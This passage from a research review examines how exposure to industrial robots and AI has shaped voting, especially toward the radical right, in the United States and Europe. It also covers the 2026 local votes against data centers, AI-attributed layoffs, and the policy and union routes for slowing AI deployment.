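| **Exposure** | | 0.06 × 15 + 0.94 × 0.1 = **0.99** | 0.015 × 15 + 0.985 × 0.1 = **0.32** |

The results are realistic. Between 2011 and 2015, exposure rose by more than 0.99 in a quarter of American counties and by less than 0.33 in another quarter.

Researchers leave robot purchases by town A's own factories out of the calculation because a local boom or a strong local union could affect both those purchases and how people vote. National trends in car making don't depend on one town. But town A gets a high score simply for making cars, so researchers have to rule out other reasons why car towns might vote differently.

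### The American election of 2016

Frey and colleagues compared exposure with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote from 2012 to 2016 in 3,108 counties. Each additional unit of exposure was associated with a gain of 2.0 percentage points for Donald Trump. The figure fell to 1.2 points when they adjusted for differences such as education, race, unemployment, factory employment and competition from Chinese imports. It fell to 0.5 points when they compared counties only with others in the same state.

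They also used an instrumental variable, as Caprettini and Voth did with soil and threshing machines. They recalculated exposure from the industries each area had in 1980, which events in the 2010s could not have changed. This raised the estimate within states to 1.3 points per unit. At that rate, town A would have swung toward Trump by about 0.9 points more than town B. A version based on robots in ten European countries gave 6.8 points, but its standard error of 5.9 makes it too imprecise to be useful.

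Going back to 1980 removes the effect of recent changes in local industry, but many places that made cars then still did in 2016, and Trump aimed his attacks on trade with Mexico at those places. Frey and colleagues adjusted for Chinese imports and for jobs that could move abroad, but not specifically for Mexican competition, so their estimate may include some of the effect of that competition.

They then calculated who would have won if exposure to robots had grown more slowly from 2011 to 2015. A candidate needed 270 electoral votes:

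| Growth in exposure | Trump's margin in Michigan | In Wisconsin | In Pennsylvania | Electoral votes for Hillary Clinton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0.22% | 0.76% | 0.72% | 232 |
| 10% lower | −0.20% | 0.66% | 0.64% | 248 |
| 75% lower | −2.92% | −0.05% | 0.15% | 258 |
| 95% lower | −3.75% | −0.26% | −0.01% | 278 |

Clinton's victory in the last row depends on using the instrumental estimate and on winning Pennsylvania by a few hundred votes. With the simple estimate of 0.5 points per unit, she gains only Michigan, and Trump wins by 290 electoral votes to 248. The margin of error around the instrumental estimate runs from about 0.6 to 2.1 points, which is wide enough to allow either result. In an election this close, anything that moved Midwestern votes by a point could have decided it.

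Robots probably helped Trump somewhat in industrial areas. County results can't show whether the voters who switched were displaced workers or their neighbors. Trump barely mentioned technology, but he promised to bring back mining and manufacturing jobs, and machines had taken over many of those jobs.

### Western Europe

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were The Robots*, used a similar regional measure to study 83 parliamentary elections in 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016. Their instrumental variable was the number of robots the same industries installed in other countries. Within each country and election, more exposed regions shifted toward nationalist and radical-right parties. Left-wing parties gained nothing, and the mainstream left may have lost votes.

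A person's current job can be a misleading measure of their exposure to automation. Someone who lost a job in a car factory to a robot and now cleans a restaurant would appear to be unaffected. Anelli and colleagues instead used data from the early 1990s to estimate which occupations a person of the same age, gender, education and region would probably have had before most of the robots arrived. They weighted each occupation by how easily machines could do it, then multiplied the result by the growth of robots in the person's country. They calculated this score for about 100,000 people who had told the European Social Survey how they voted.

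*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) is the final version of this work. According to Bocconi University, where all three work, someone more exposed to automation than three quarters of the sample was 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than someone more exposed than only one quarter. That is a large difference, because average support for these parties was about 5 percent. In northern France in 2002, the gap between the most and least exposed people reached 6.5 points.

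The weakness of the individual measure is that, within a single election, a person's score depends only on age, gender, education and region, and less educated men may favor the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots. The 2019 version didn't adjust separately for those traits, because the score consists of them. In 2021 Anelli and colleagues found that the effect remained after they adjusted for hostility to immigrants, traditional values, worries about status and the effects of globalization. The regional results show an effect in the same direction without relying on personal traits. The evidence for the direction of the effect is therefore good, but the estimate of 3.5 points may be too high.

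In *The 'Losers of Automation'* (2019), Zhen Jie Im and colleagues used European Social Survey data from 11 countries and classified people by their current occupation's risk of automation. Workers in riskier occupations were more likely to vote for the radical right. According to a summary by the Institute for the Future of Work, the typical convert to the radical right was "just about managing" and afraid of decline. People already in hardship tended to lose interest in politics. Because the researchers used current occupations, they would have missed any effect of automation on a former car worker who now works in a restaurant.

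Thomas Kurer's *The Declining Middle* (2020) followed the same people over many years in Britain, Germany and Switzerland. Most people in routine jobs, such as machine operators and clerks, kept their jobs while their occupations shrank and lost standing compared with others. This relative decline was associated with support for the populist right more than poverty was. Many of these voters still had the job they were worried about, so it is slightly misleading to summarize this research as "displaced workers turn to the radical right."

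### Workers who gained, and warnings that changed little

Technology also affects the votes of workers who benefit from it. In *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar* (2022), Aina Gallego, Thomas Kurer and Nikolas Schöll combined a long-running survey of British workers with data on each industry's investment in computers and software between 1997 and 2017. Digital technology raised the earnings of workers with middling or high levels of education. As their industries adopted more of it, these workers became more likely to vote and to support the Conservatives and whichever party was in government. An earlier version of the study also found that workers who lost out were more likely to support UKIP, a radical-right party, but the data were too limited for firm conclusions.

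Robots and office computers affect different people, so this result doesn't contradict the others. But it illustrates why the regional studies can't show whether automation hurts governments overall. They compare more exposed places with less exposed ones, so they would miss a nationwide rise in support for the government.

In three experiments for *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), Baobao Zhang gave American workers information about how automation was affecting jobs. The information convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but it did not change which welfare, immigration or trade policies they wanted. These results don't refute the voting studies, because reading a few paragraphs is very different from watching a factory shrink for ten years, and the robot studies never assumed that voters knew robots were to blame. The experiments do suggest that telling people about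 automation won't by itself produce a political reaction.

### Why the radical right and not the left

Anelli and colleagues cite two studies in which workers in automatable jobs wanted the government to do more to reduce inequality. Even so, such workers on the whole haven't voted for the left.

Kurer's explanation is social status. A factory job gave a man without a degree a respected place in his town, and unemployment benefits can't replace that respect. Radical-right parties promise to restore a past in which people valued such work. *Downward Mobility and Far-Right Party Support* adds evidence based on people's occupations, not just their feelings. Across Western Europe, people whose occupations had lower status than their parents' were more likely to vote for the far right, and the link was strongest after about 2010. Some had lost status because of globalization or for other reasons,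 so the result isn't specific to automation. Status can't be the full explanation, since Anelli and colleagues still found an effect of robots after adjusting for it.

Misplaced blame could explain why discontented workers want tariffs and border controls. In one experiment that Anelli and colleagues cite, participants chose to lay off more immigrants when the company was replacing workers with machines than when it was restructuring for unspecified reasons. In another, people preferred protection from imports even when they knew technology had caused the job losses. *Income change and sympathy for right‐wing populist parties in the Netherlands* reviews research in which economic losses made people angry at those they blamed and eager to reserve welfare for their own group. Correcting the mistake may not change these preferences much, since Zhang's participants kept their views on trade and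 immigration after learning about automation.

Distrust gives workers a reason to discount promises of redistribution. People more exposed to robots were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and felt less able to influence politics. Anelli and colleagues suggest that promises to compensate those who lost out became less credible as governments ran short of money, especially after the 2008 financial crisis. But distrust could just as easily lead voters to the radical left, so it better explains why they leave the main parties than which party they choose instead.

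The parties available to voters also matter. Social democrats moved toward the center on economic policy and attracted more educated, socially liberal voters, while the unions that had connected them to factory workers shrank. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig says he and his colleagues suspect that the decline of unions partly explains why the reaction was right-wing, and that they are collecting data to test this. Radical-right parties promised broad protection, sometimes including taxes on companies that use robots. In the United States in 2016, voters who wanted to reject the establishment had only one major candidate offering to do so.

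Status seems to best explain which workers became discontented, but the parties available to them and whom they blamed better explain how they voted. If so, the turn to the radical right was not inevitable, and a left-wing party that workers trusted to protect their jobs might have won some of the same votes.

### Whether welfare spending weakened the effect

If automation turns people to the radical right because they lose income, generous welfare should weaken the effect. *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?* (Gingrich 2019) examined this. According to *What is Work For?* (Jacobs 2026), generous welfare did not appear to soften the political reaction to automation in Gingrich's research.

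That is discouraging for governments that hope to win acceptance of AI through welfare spending, but the evidence has limits. Governments spend more on welfare when more people are out of work, so high spending can be a sign of the unemployment it is meant to relieve. Countries with generous welfare also differ from others in their parties and voting systems. And national spending doesn't show what any particular worker received. Margalit's research on American retraining, which concerned help for specific workers, was more encouraging.

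Kurer's findings suggest another reason why welfare may not have helped. Unemployment benefits and severance pay go only to people who have lost their jobs, so they don't help a machine operator who is still employed but sees the trade declining.

Jacobs thinks compensation may fail because a job provides more than pay. In Jacobs's model, the yearly payment T that would make up for leaving a job is:

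T = M + (W − H)/α

M is the person's salary. W is what they get from working besides money, such as purpose, company and status, and H is how much of those things they would have without the job. Dividing W − H by α, the value of an extra dollar to that person, converts it into money. Someone who earns $40,000 a year and would lose purpose and company worth $5,000 a year needs $45,000 a year to be as well off without the job. If the government replaces only the salary, this person is still $5,000 a year worse off.

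Jacobs tested the idea in a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in the summer of 2026. A fifth of workers said they would keep their jobs even if they were offered a guaranteed income of 120 percent of their salary instead, but three quarters said they would leave for their full salary or less. Among those who named a figure, people who worked mainly for a sense of purpose typically asked for 80 percent of their salary, compared with 70 percent for those who worked mainly for money.

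So most people said they would take a pay cut to stop working. That is hard to reconcile with the view that most displaced workers would still feel aggrieved if they were fully compensated. But saying in a survey that you would give up your job is easier than doing it, and someone who would happily resign might still resent being replaced by a machine.

### From robots to AI

Jacobs, who works at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, also asked the same people about AI and politics. Respondents who thought AI was likely to replace them within ten years were no more likely than others to favor a right-wing or populist party. This was true whether they worked mainly for pay, purpose, company or status.

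Jacobs found that expecting AI to harm jobs across one's industry was, if anything, linked to less support for right-wing or populist parties, the opposite of the pattern for robots. Among people who worked mainly for purpose, a one-standard-deviation increase in this expectation was associated with about 18 percent lower odds of favoring such a party. Among those who worked mainly for status, the odds were about 13 percent lower. The other two groups showed no clear difference.

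Only the British respondents answered more detailed questions. Those who expected AI to harm their industry were more likely to believe that the political and economic system is rigged. In the robot studies, people with a similar distrust were more likely to support the radical right. But white-collar workers who feared for their own jobs leaned slightly to the left on economic questions, while manual workers' fears were not clearly related to their economic views.

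These results have several limitations. People who say AI will replace them may not be worried about it. Of those who expected to be replaced and who worked mainly for purpose, company or status, about half thought AI would improve the availability of work in their industry. The Indian sample came from an online panel in which 77 percent had degrees. The survey measured opinions only once, so people's political views may have shaped their expectations of AI as well as the reverse.

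A further problem is that populist parties were in power in two of the four countries. To vote against the government in 2026, an American angry about AI had to vote against Trump's party, and an Indian had to vote against Narendra Modi's. In 2016, a vote for Trump was a vote against the party in the White House. If automation mainly turns people against whoever governs, it could help the populist right when it is in opposition and hurt it when it is in power.

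Knotz (2025), in *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated*, found a pattern closer to the one for robots. Knotz used a survey of 27 mostly wealthy countries from October and November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. About a third of the 23,420 respondents in or seeking work thought a robot, software, an algorithm or AI would probably replace them within five years, and graduates were about as worried as everyone else. Worried graduates were around three percentage points more likely than other graduates to support the populist right. They were also about two points less likely to support the left, but that difference could be due to chance.

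Knotz's findings suggest that a degree doesn't protect people from the reaction seen among factory workers, but the evidence isn't strong. Knotz tested four party families and found a clear effect for only one. Among people without degrees, those who felt replaceable supported the populist right slightly less, which doesn't fit the earlier research and could be due to chance. The survey also measured worries about technology in general, at a time when few office workers had used the kind of AI that now threatens their jobs.

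Knotz tested whether worried graduates chose the populist right because of its social policies. Earlier research had found that people who feel replaceable support unemployment benefits and robot taxes more than others do, and support training less, perhaps because training takes years to help them. This is a problem for governments that mainly offer workers retraining, even if the public as a whole likes it. But Knotz found that these preferences explained only a small part of the shift to the right. He suspects that feeling threatened makes people more authoritarian, but he couldn't test this with the survey.

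The two surveys used different questions in different countries and were almost four years apart, a period of rapid progress in AI, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Together they make it doubtful that people who fear AI will move to the radical right as reliably as people exposed to robots did. Parties' positions have also changed, with radical-right parties now mostly calling AI an opportunity when they discuss work in parliament, so people who want protection from it may turn to other parties.

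The larger change may be among people who have so far benefited from technology. The educated British workers whom Gallego and colleagues studied had gained from computers and supported the governing party. Many do the kind of office work that AI can now take over. If technology starts to hurt them, governments will lose some of their most reliable supporters and face new opponents.

Researchers will find AI's effect on votes harder to measure than that of robots. Robots were concentrated in a few industries, such as car making, so researchers could compare car towns with other places. Nearly every city has accountants, programmers and call center workers, so exposure to AI may vary less between places. If AI turned voters against the government by the same amount everywhere, a comparison between places would show no effect. Nobody seems to have published an estimate for AI comparable to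 Frey and colleagues' estimate for robots, and the American elections of November 2026 are probably too recent for one.

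## Opposition to AI in 2026 and what it does to deployment

In November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, which house the computers that AI runs on, and voted against the data centers in 40. AI had displaced few workers by then, and many of these voters worried mainly about electricity and water. Their votes may slow the construction of data centers, but they do much less to stop employers from replacing people with AI.

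### How many jobs AI has taken

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American company that helps laid-off people find work, tracks the job cuts that employers announce and the reasons they give. From January through October 2026, employers cited AI for 121,401 cuts, about a fifth of all those announced, according to Cameron's *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*. They cited it for another 20,992 in November, bringing the year's AI-attributed cuts to 142,393, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The eleven-month total was 2.6 times that of the same months in 2025.

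The total averages about 13,000 a month. American employers laid off 1.6 million people in September alone, so AI would account for less than 1 percent of layoffs even if it had caused every cut that employers blamed on it. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Goldman Sachs economists who noted that the year began with fears of a wave of AI layoffs but the layoff rate stayed historically low. Unemployment was 4 percent in November, though employers cut 6,000 jobs that month when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to the Associated Press's *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

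AI may not have caused all the cuts that employers attributed to it. Challenger records the reasons employers give without checking whether they are true. An executive may prefer crediting AI to admitting that sales are falling. Cameron quotes Kate Fortmueller, who studies film and television labor and thinks AI is often a "convenient boogey-man" for cuts that executives wanted to make anyway.

The monthly figures also vary too much to track what AI can do. Employers cited AI for 38,579 job cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. A few large announcements can produce such swings. In November the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and named AI among its reasons. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld 2026) counts 16,807 cuts in consumer products that month and 15,790 in Ohio, where the company has its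 headquarters. So much of November's increase probably comes from one company's plan for the next four years, and companies don't always carry out such plans.

Other companies cut staff to pay for AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that compiles the count, said in April that the money for individual jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs themselves. A worker dismissed for that reason has lost a job because of AI, but AI isn't necessarily doing the work. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor data company Lightcast, said in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that she did not see mass replacement of workers in the data.

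Challenger's count can also be too low, because it leaves out companies that stop hiring or don't replace people who leave. Goldman estimates that, as of June, AI was reducing employment in the affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). It finds the effects in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. The bank's economist Sarah Dong called AI's impact on the labor market "increasingly visible in recent months" (Wilkins 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). So AI has probably displaced some workers in a few occupations, but not enough to show up clearly in national unemployment.

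Building data centers has created jobs. Goldman estimates that employment in the kinds of construction involved has risen 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022. These jobs end when the buildings are finished, but until then they give many construction workers a reason to support AI.

### What the opponents did and asked for

The data center votes grew out of local campaigns. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) lists at least 50 measures in 13 states during the year, including six in which voters decided against development before November and three due in December. Of the 50, 24 were bans or temporary pauses, 10 were nonbinding advisory questions, 9 concerned particular projects, and 7 set rules for approval or zoning. Residents put most of the measures on the ballot by collecting signatures.

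The figure of 40 out of 41 is a poor estimate of national opinion, because people organize petitions where a project has already angered them. But polls suggest that opposition is widespread. In a Gallup poll in March, 71 percent of Americans opposed data center construction in their area, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that the same share of Ohioans favored a temporary ban in October. Backers of a permanent statewide ban on large data centers nevertheless failed to collect the 413,487 signatures they needed to put it on Ohio's ballot.

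Candidates in both parties responded to the opposition to data centers. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that in Texas, the new Democratic governor had called for a moratorium and the new Democratic senator had called for an end to the state's tax break for data centers. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for Senate in Michigan, also supported a one-year moratorium. These examples don't show that data centers decided the races, because voters were also choosing between the parties on other issues.

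*The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), a report Senator Bernie Sanders ordered from the Senate HELP Committee's minority staff, contains the most alarming forecast of job losses in this debate. The staff asked ChatGPT to predict which tasks in federal descriptions of American jobs AI and automation could do. From the answers, they concluded that these technologies could replace nearly 100 million jobs within ten years, including those of 89 percent of fast food and counter workers and 64 percent of accountants.

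The Senate staff's estimate is about nine times the consulting firm McKinsey's. *Around 11 million US workers may face AI displacement* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports McKinsey's estimate that 11 million workers may need to change jobs within a decade. The Senate staff admitted that their own estimate has all of ChatGPT's limitations and describes only one possible future. A language model contains no special information about what employers will do, and a list of tasks that machines could perform doesn't account for what customers would buy at lower prices.

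Most of the Senate staff's demands are about who gets the gains from AI. They want a 32-hour week without loss of pay, a tax on large companies that replace workers with machines, and at least 20 percent of large companies' stock for their workers. None of these would ban companies from using AI, though the tax would make displacement more expensive. Sanders has also introduced a bill for a national moratorium on new data centers. *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026) describes another of his proposals, a one-time 50 percent tax on AI companies' stock that would go into a public fund.

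Unions have asked for more direct limits on how employers use AI. According to Garekar, the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, wants employers to disclose their use of AI and guarantee that it won't lead to layoffs or pay cuts. It also wants to ban automated decisions about hiring, firing and discipline. National Nurses United, a union of more than 225,000 nurses, wants hospitals to get union approval for any technology that affects patient care.

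The wider public seems willing to support some of this opposition. In a February survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg center, 17 percent of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade. Almost two thirds, including majorities of Democrats and Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate it.

### Electricity, water, safety and jobs

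People who vote against a data center may not oppose AI itself. Voters told Newsweek that they worried about water and electricity use, noise, land and pressure on the local grid. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) also lists job creation among the public's concerns, but complaining that a data center will employ few people is different from fearing that AI will take one's own job.

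The timing also suggests that layoffs were not the main cause of the opposition. AI-related job cuts peaked in May, and employers announced fewer than 9,000 between August and October, while the campaign against data centers was growing. In October, the Goldman economist Joseph Briggs wrote that worries about imminent displacement had cooled since the spring (reported in Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Opposition driven by fear of layoffs should have cooled too. But such fears may form slowly, and jobs were hard to find all year.

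Each worry calls for a different remedy, and stopping a data center helps with only some of them:

| Worry | What could ease it without less AI | Effect of stopping a local data center |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | The developer pays for new power plants and lines | May keep prices down on the same grid |
| Water, noise and land | Different cooling, or another site | Solves the problem locally |
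| Losing a job | New jobs, income support or guarantees against layoffs | Almost none, since employers can use AI that runs elsewhere |
| Dangerous AI systems | Outside testing and control of the most powerful models | Almost none, unless many places do the same |

A company can win over some opponents by paying their electricity costs, but that does nothing for a customer service worker who fears being replaced. Opponents who disagree about AI can still vote together against a data center, much as hungry people and weavers joined the same crowds in Lancashire in 1812. They may split up once a developer meets one group's demands.

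Worry about jobs is easier to isolate in a survey by Stefano Sacchi, Gregorio Buzzelli and colleagues, which asked people about AI's possible effects on employment. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports answers from 24,493 people in nine European countries, South Korea and the United States. The paper dates the survey to spring 2024 in one place and to 2024 and 2025 in another, but either way people answered before the 2026 arguments over AI.

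Respondents considered scenarios in which employers' use of AI had different effects on jobs and profits, and said how strictly the government should regulate it. They wanted the strictest rules when AI eliminated jobs without earning the company more money. Support for strict rules fell sharply when AI also created jobs. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the scenarios changed opinions across the political spectrum, as strongly among radical-right voters as among any other group.

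People seem to have objected most to job losses that benefited nobody, even more than to those that made a company richer, so resentment of corporate profits alone probably doesn't explain their opposition. This is encouraging for governments that want to promote AI, because visible new jobs might reduce the demand for strict rules. But the survey's scenarios presented the new jobs as certain, and a government can only promise them. The survey also can't show whether people care enough about regulation to change their vote, whereas the research on robots and the radical right tried to measure effects on voting.

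From the start, majorities in all 11 countries wanted an independent authority to oversee generative AI, ranging from about 60 percent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 percent in Britain.

### How opponents can slow AI and how firms get around them

AI is deployed in both data centers and workplaces, and most opponents in 2026 targeted the data centers. Local governments can block these because developers need their permission to build. Four Ohio towns, including Conneaut and Defiance, voted to ban data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, a limit meant for the largest sites. Five others banned data centers altogether.

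A developer that loses in one town can look for another or go to court, and many of the pauses last only 180 days or a year. In September 2025, four of the five board members of Saline Township, Michigan, rejected a $7 billion project by OpenAI, Oracle and the developer Related Digital (Lord, 2026). Residents feared higher utility bills, though OpenAI had promised to supply its own power. After the developer and the landowners sued, the township settled and let the project go ahead.

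Local refusals still cost money. According to Fortune (2026), Morgan Stanley told investors in August that "capital alone no longer clears a site" and advised them to treat political backlash as a risk, like the supply of land or power. After the election, Stephanie Aliaga of J.P. Morgan, whom Cameron quotes, expected longer negotiations, higher costs and more delays, but noted that earlier attempts to slow construction had been temporary or had "struggled to advance". Local bans have so far blocked only a small part of the expansion, since companies worldwide are spending more than $1 trillion on AI equipment and buildings in 2026.

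Local bans also do little for workers. Clerks who kept a computer out of an office in Calcutta kept the paperwork too, but a ban in Granville, Ohio, doesn't protect an accountant there, because the employer can buy AI that runs in Texas or Norway. Bans would help only if enough places adopted them to make computing scarce and AI more expensive than the people it might replace.

State legislatures can affect many more projects at once. Virginia's Senate passed a budget bill that would end a $1.6 billion tax break for data center equipment, according to Brookings. The research group Good Jobs First estimates that a similar exemption in Texas costs close to $3.3 billion. A government that ends a subsidy stops paying for a technology but still permits it. A company that expects large profits may build there anyway, or it can choose a state that still offers the subsidy.

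A state law on how employers use AI would be harder to avoid, because a company can't easily move its customers and staff. But national governments can override or discourage such laws. The Senate staff note that the White House's AI Action Plan calls for cutting AI-related federal funding to states with "burdensome" rules. The European Union, which has the most extensive AI law, has postponed several of the law's obligations for high-risk systems.

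Public agencies could refuse to buy AI that replaces workers, or buy it only from suppliers that guarantee jobs. No government seems to be doing this to slow displacement in private business. The closest example, New York State's LOADinG Act, covers only the state's own employees, and an agency can still reduce its staff by leaving posts empty. Government purchasing now mostly adds to displacement, because governments that want smaller payrolls are buying AI themselves.

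Unions can affect workplaces more directly. In May 2026, after members of the NewsGuild-CWA won an arbitration case, the owner of the news website Politico had to shut down two AI tools that had published error-filled reports without editorial review. The victory applied only to particular tools at one company, and the complaint was as much about accuracy as about jobs. An employer in that position could add human review and try again, or hire fewer people. It could also lose business to a competitor without a union. Garekar notes that unions represent only a small part of the white-collar workforce at risk, so most office workers have no union contract they could use to object.

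Lawsuits and arbitration can make it more expensive to displace workers, even where they have no union. The Beijing arbitration ruling, for example, made one dismissal expensive but did not stop the company from using AI, and other employers can avoid the penalty by waiting for contracts to expire. Opponents who want a court to stop a technology itself face a longer fight. Farm workers sued over the tomato harvester, and their case lasted ten years and changed nothing. Developers can also sue, and the threat of an expensive case puts more pressure on a small township than on OpenAI.

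Sabotage is so far mainly a fear. Police in Philadelphia have warned that extremist groups could attack data centers, according to Garekar. An attack might shut one site down for a time, but companies can guard their buildings and move computing elsewhere. The Luddites did best against small workshops and failed at the large, defended mills, which data centers resemble much more closely. Violence would also give governments a reason to treat peaceful opponents as a security problem.

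A change of government can affect several of these routes at once, since new officials appoint regulators, write budgets and decide which laws to enforce. After the election, Senator Edward Markey predicted a flood of subpoenas for technology executives (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Congress can investigate companies and refuse to pass laws they want, but the president can veto a national moratorium. Donald Trump remains in office until January 2029 and has defended the data center industry (Levy, 2026, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*).

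Companies are also trying to influence which politicians win. Brookings reports that the people financing and developing AI have increased their political spending in response to the movement against data centers. Governing parties also tend to speak more favorably about AI than opposition parties do, so candidates who campaigned against data centers may become more cautious about opposing them once they are in office and need the tax revenue.

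### Surviving an election and a recession

AI deployment is stable if firms and governments would keep using AI through a change of government or a recession. The American midterms tested this only in part, because almost nothing on the ballot would have required workplaces using AI to stop. A quarter of American workplaces used AI by late 2026, and another 28 percent expected to within six months, according to Census Bureau figures that Goldman cites. Firms' use of AI therefore looks fairly secure against the kind of opposition that appeared in 2026, while plans for new data centers look less secure.

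Opposition to AI has not yet been tested by a recession. Briggs found that employers have usually done most of their automating in downturns. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady while the economy was growing, then fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and never fully recovered. In 25 occupations that earlier technology had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for each percentage-point rise in national unemployment.

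Briggs thinks AI could eventually displace up to 9 percent of American workers, or about 15 million people over a decade. How visible that would be depends on how the layoffs are spread over time. If employers laid off 15 million people at an even pace, they would lay off 125,000 a month, about ten times the number of AI-related cuts they announced each month in 2026. If half of the layoffs came in a two-year recession, employers would lay off about 312,000 people a month in those years, equal to nearly a fifth of all layoffs in September 2026.

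A recession could make AI more attractive to employers and more hated by voters. A government facing an election would then have the strongest reason to restrict AI just when struggling companies most wanted the savings. Apart from politics, a recession might also slow data center construction by making it harder to finance.

In an analysis for the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington research center, Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek contrast two futures. In one, which they call a "runaway scenario", AI displaces workers widely. In the other, "regulatory friction" and "public skepticism" keep AI from spreading everywhere, and its effects on the labor market stay "manageable", according to Cameron.

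The slower scenario could be more stable. If fewer people lose their jobs at once, fewer have a reason to demand a ban, and employers have time to create other work. In the runaway scenario, companies might deploy AI quickly and then face a much angrier public. Companies might also become so dependent on AI that no government would dare to switch it off.

It isn't clear, though, that the opposition of 2026 is leading toward the slower scenario. Public skepticism can limit job losses only if it affects how employers use AI, and so far it has mostly affected where companies can build. Friction inside companies may matter more for now. The political writer Richard Hanania, whom Lichtenberg quotes, thinks managers will keep people whose work AI could do because, for example, they want loyal subordinates or don't want to feel like bad people. This reluctance doesn't depend on laws or votes, but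 it is likely to weaken when a company is losing money.

Goldman expects neither a recession nor a large wave of workers being displaced by AI in 2027. It thinks AI will begin to have a larger effect on jobs in the years after that, which include the November 2028 presidential election.
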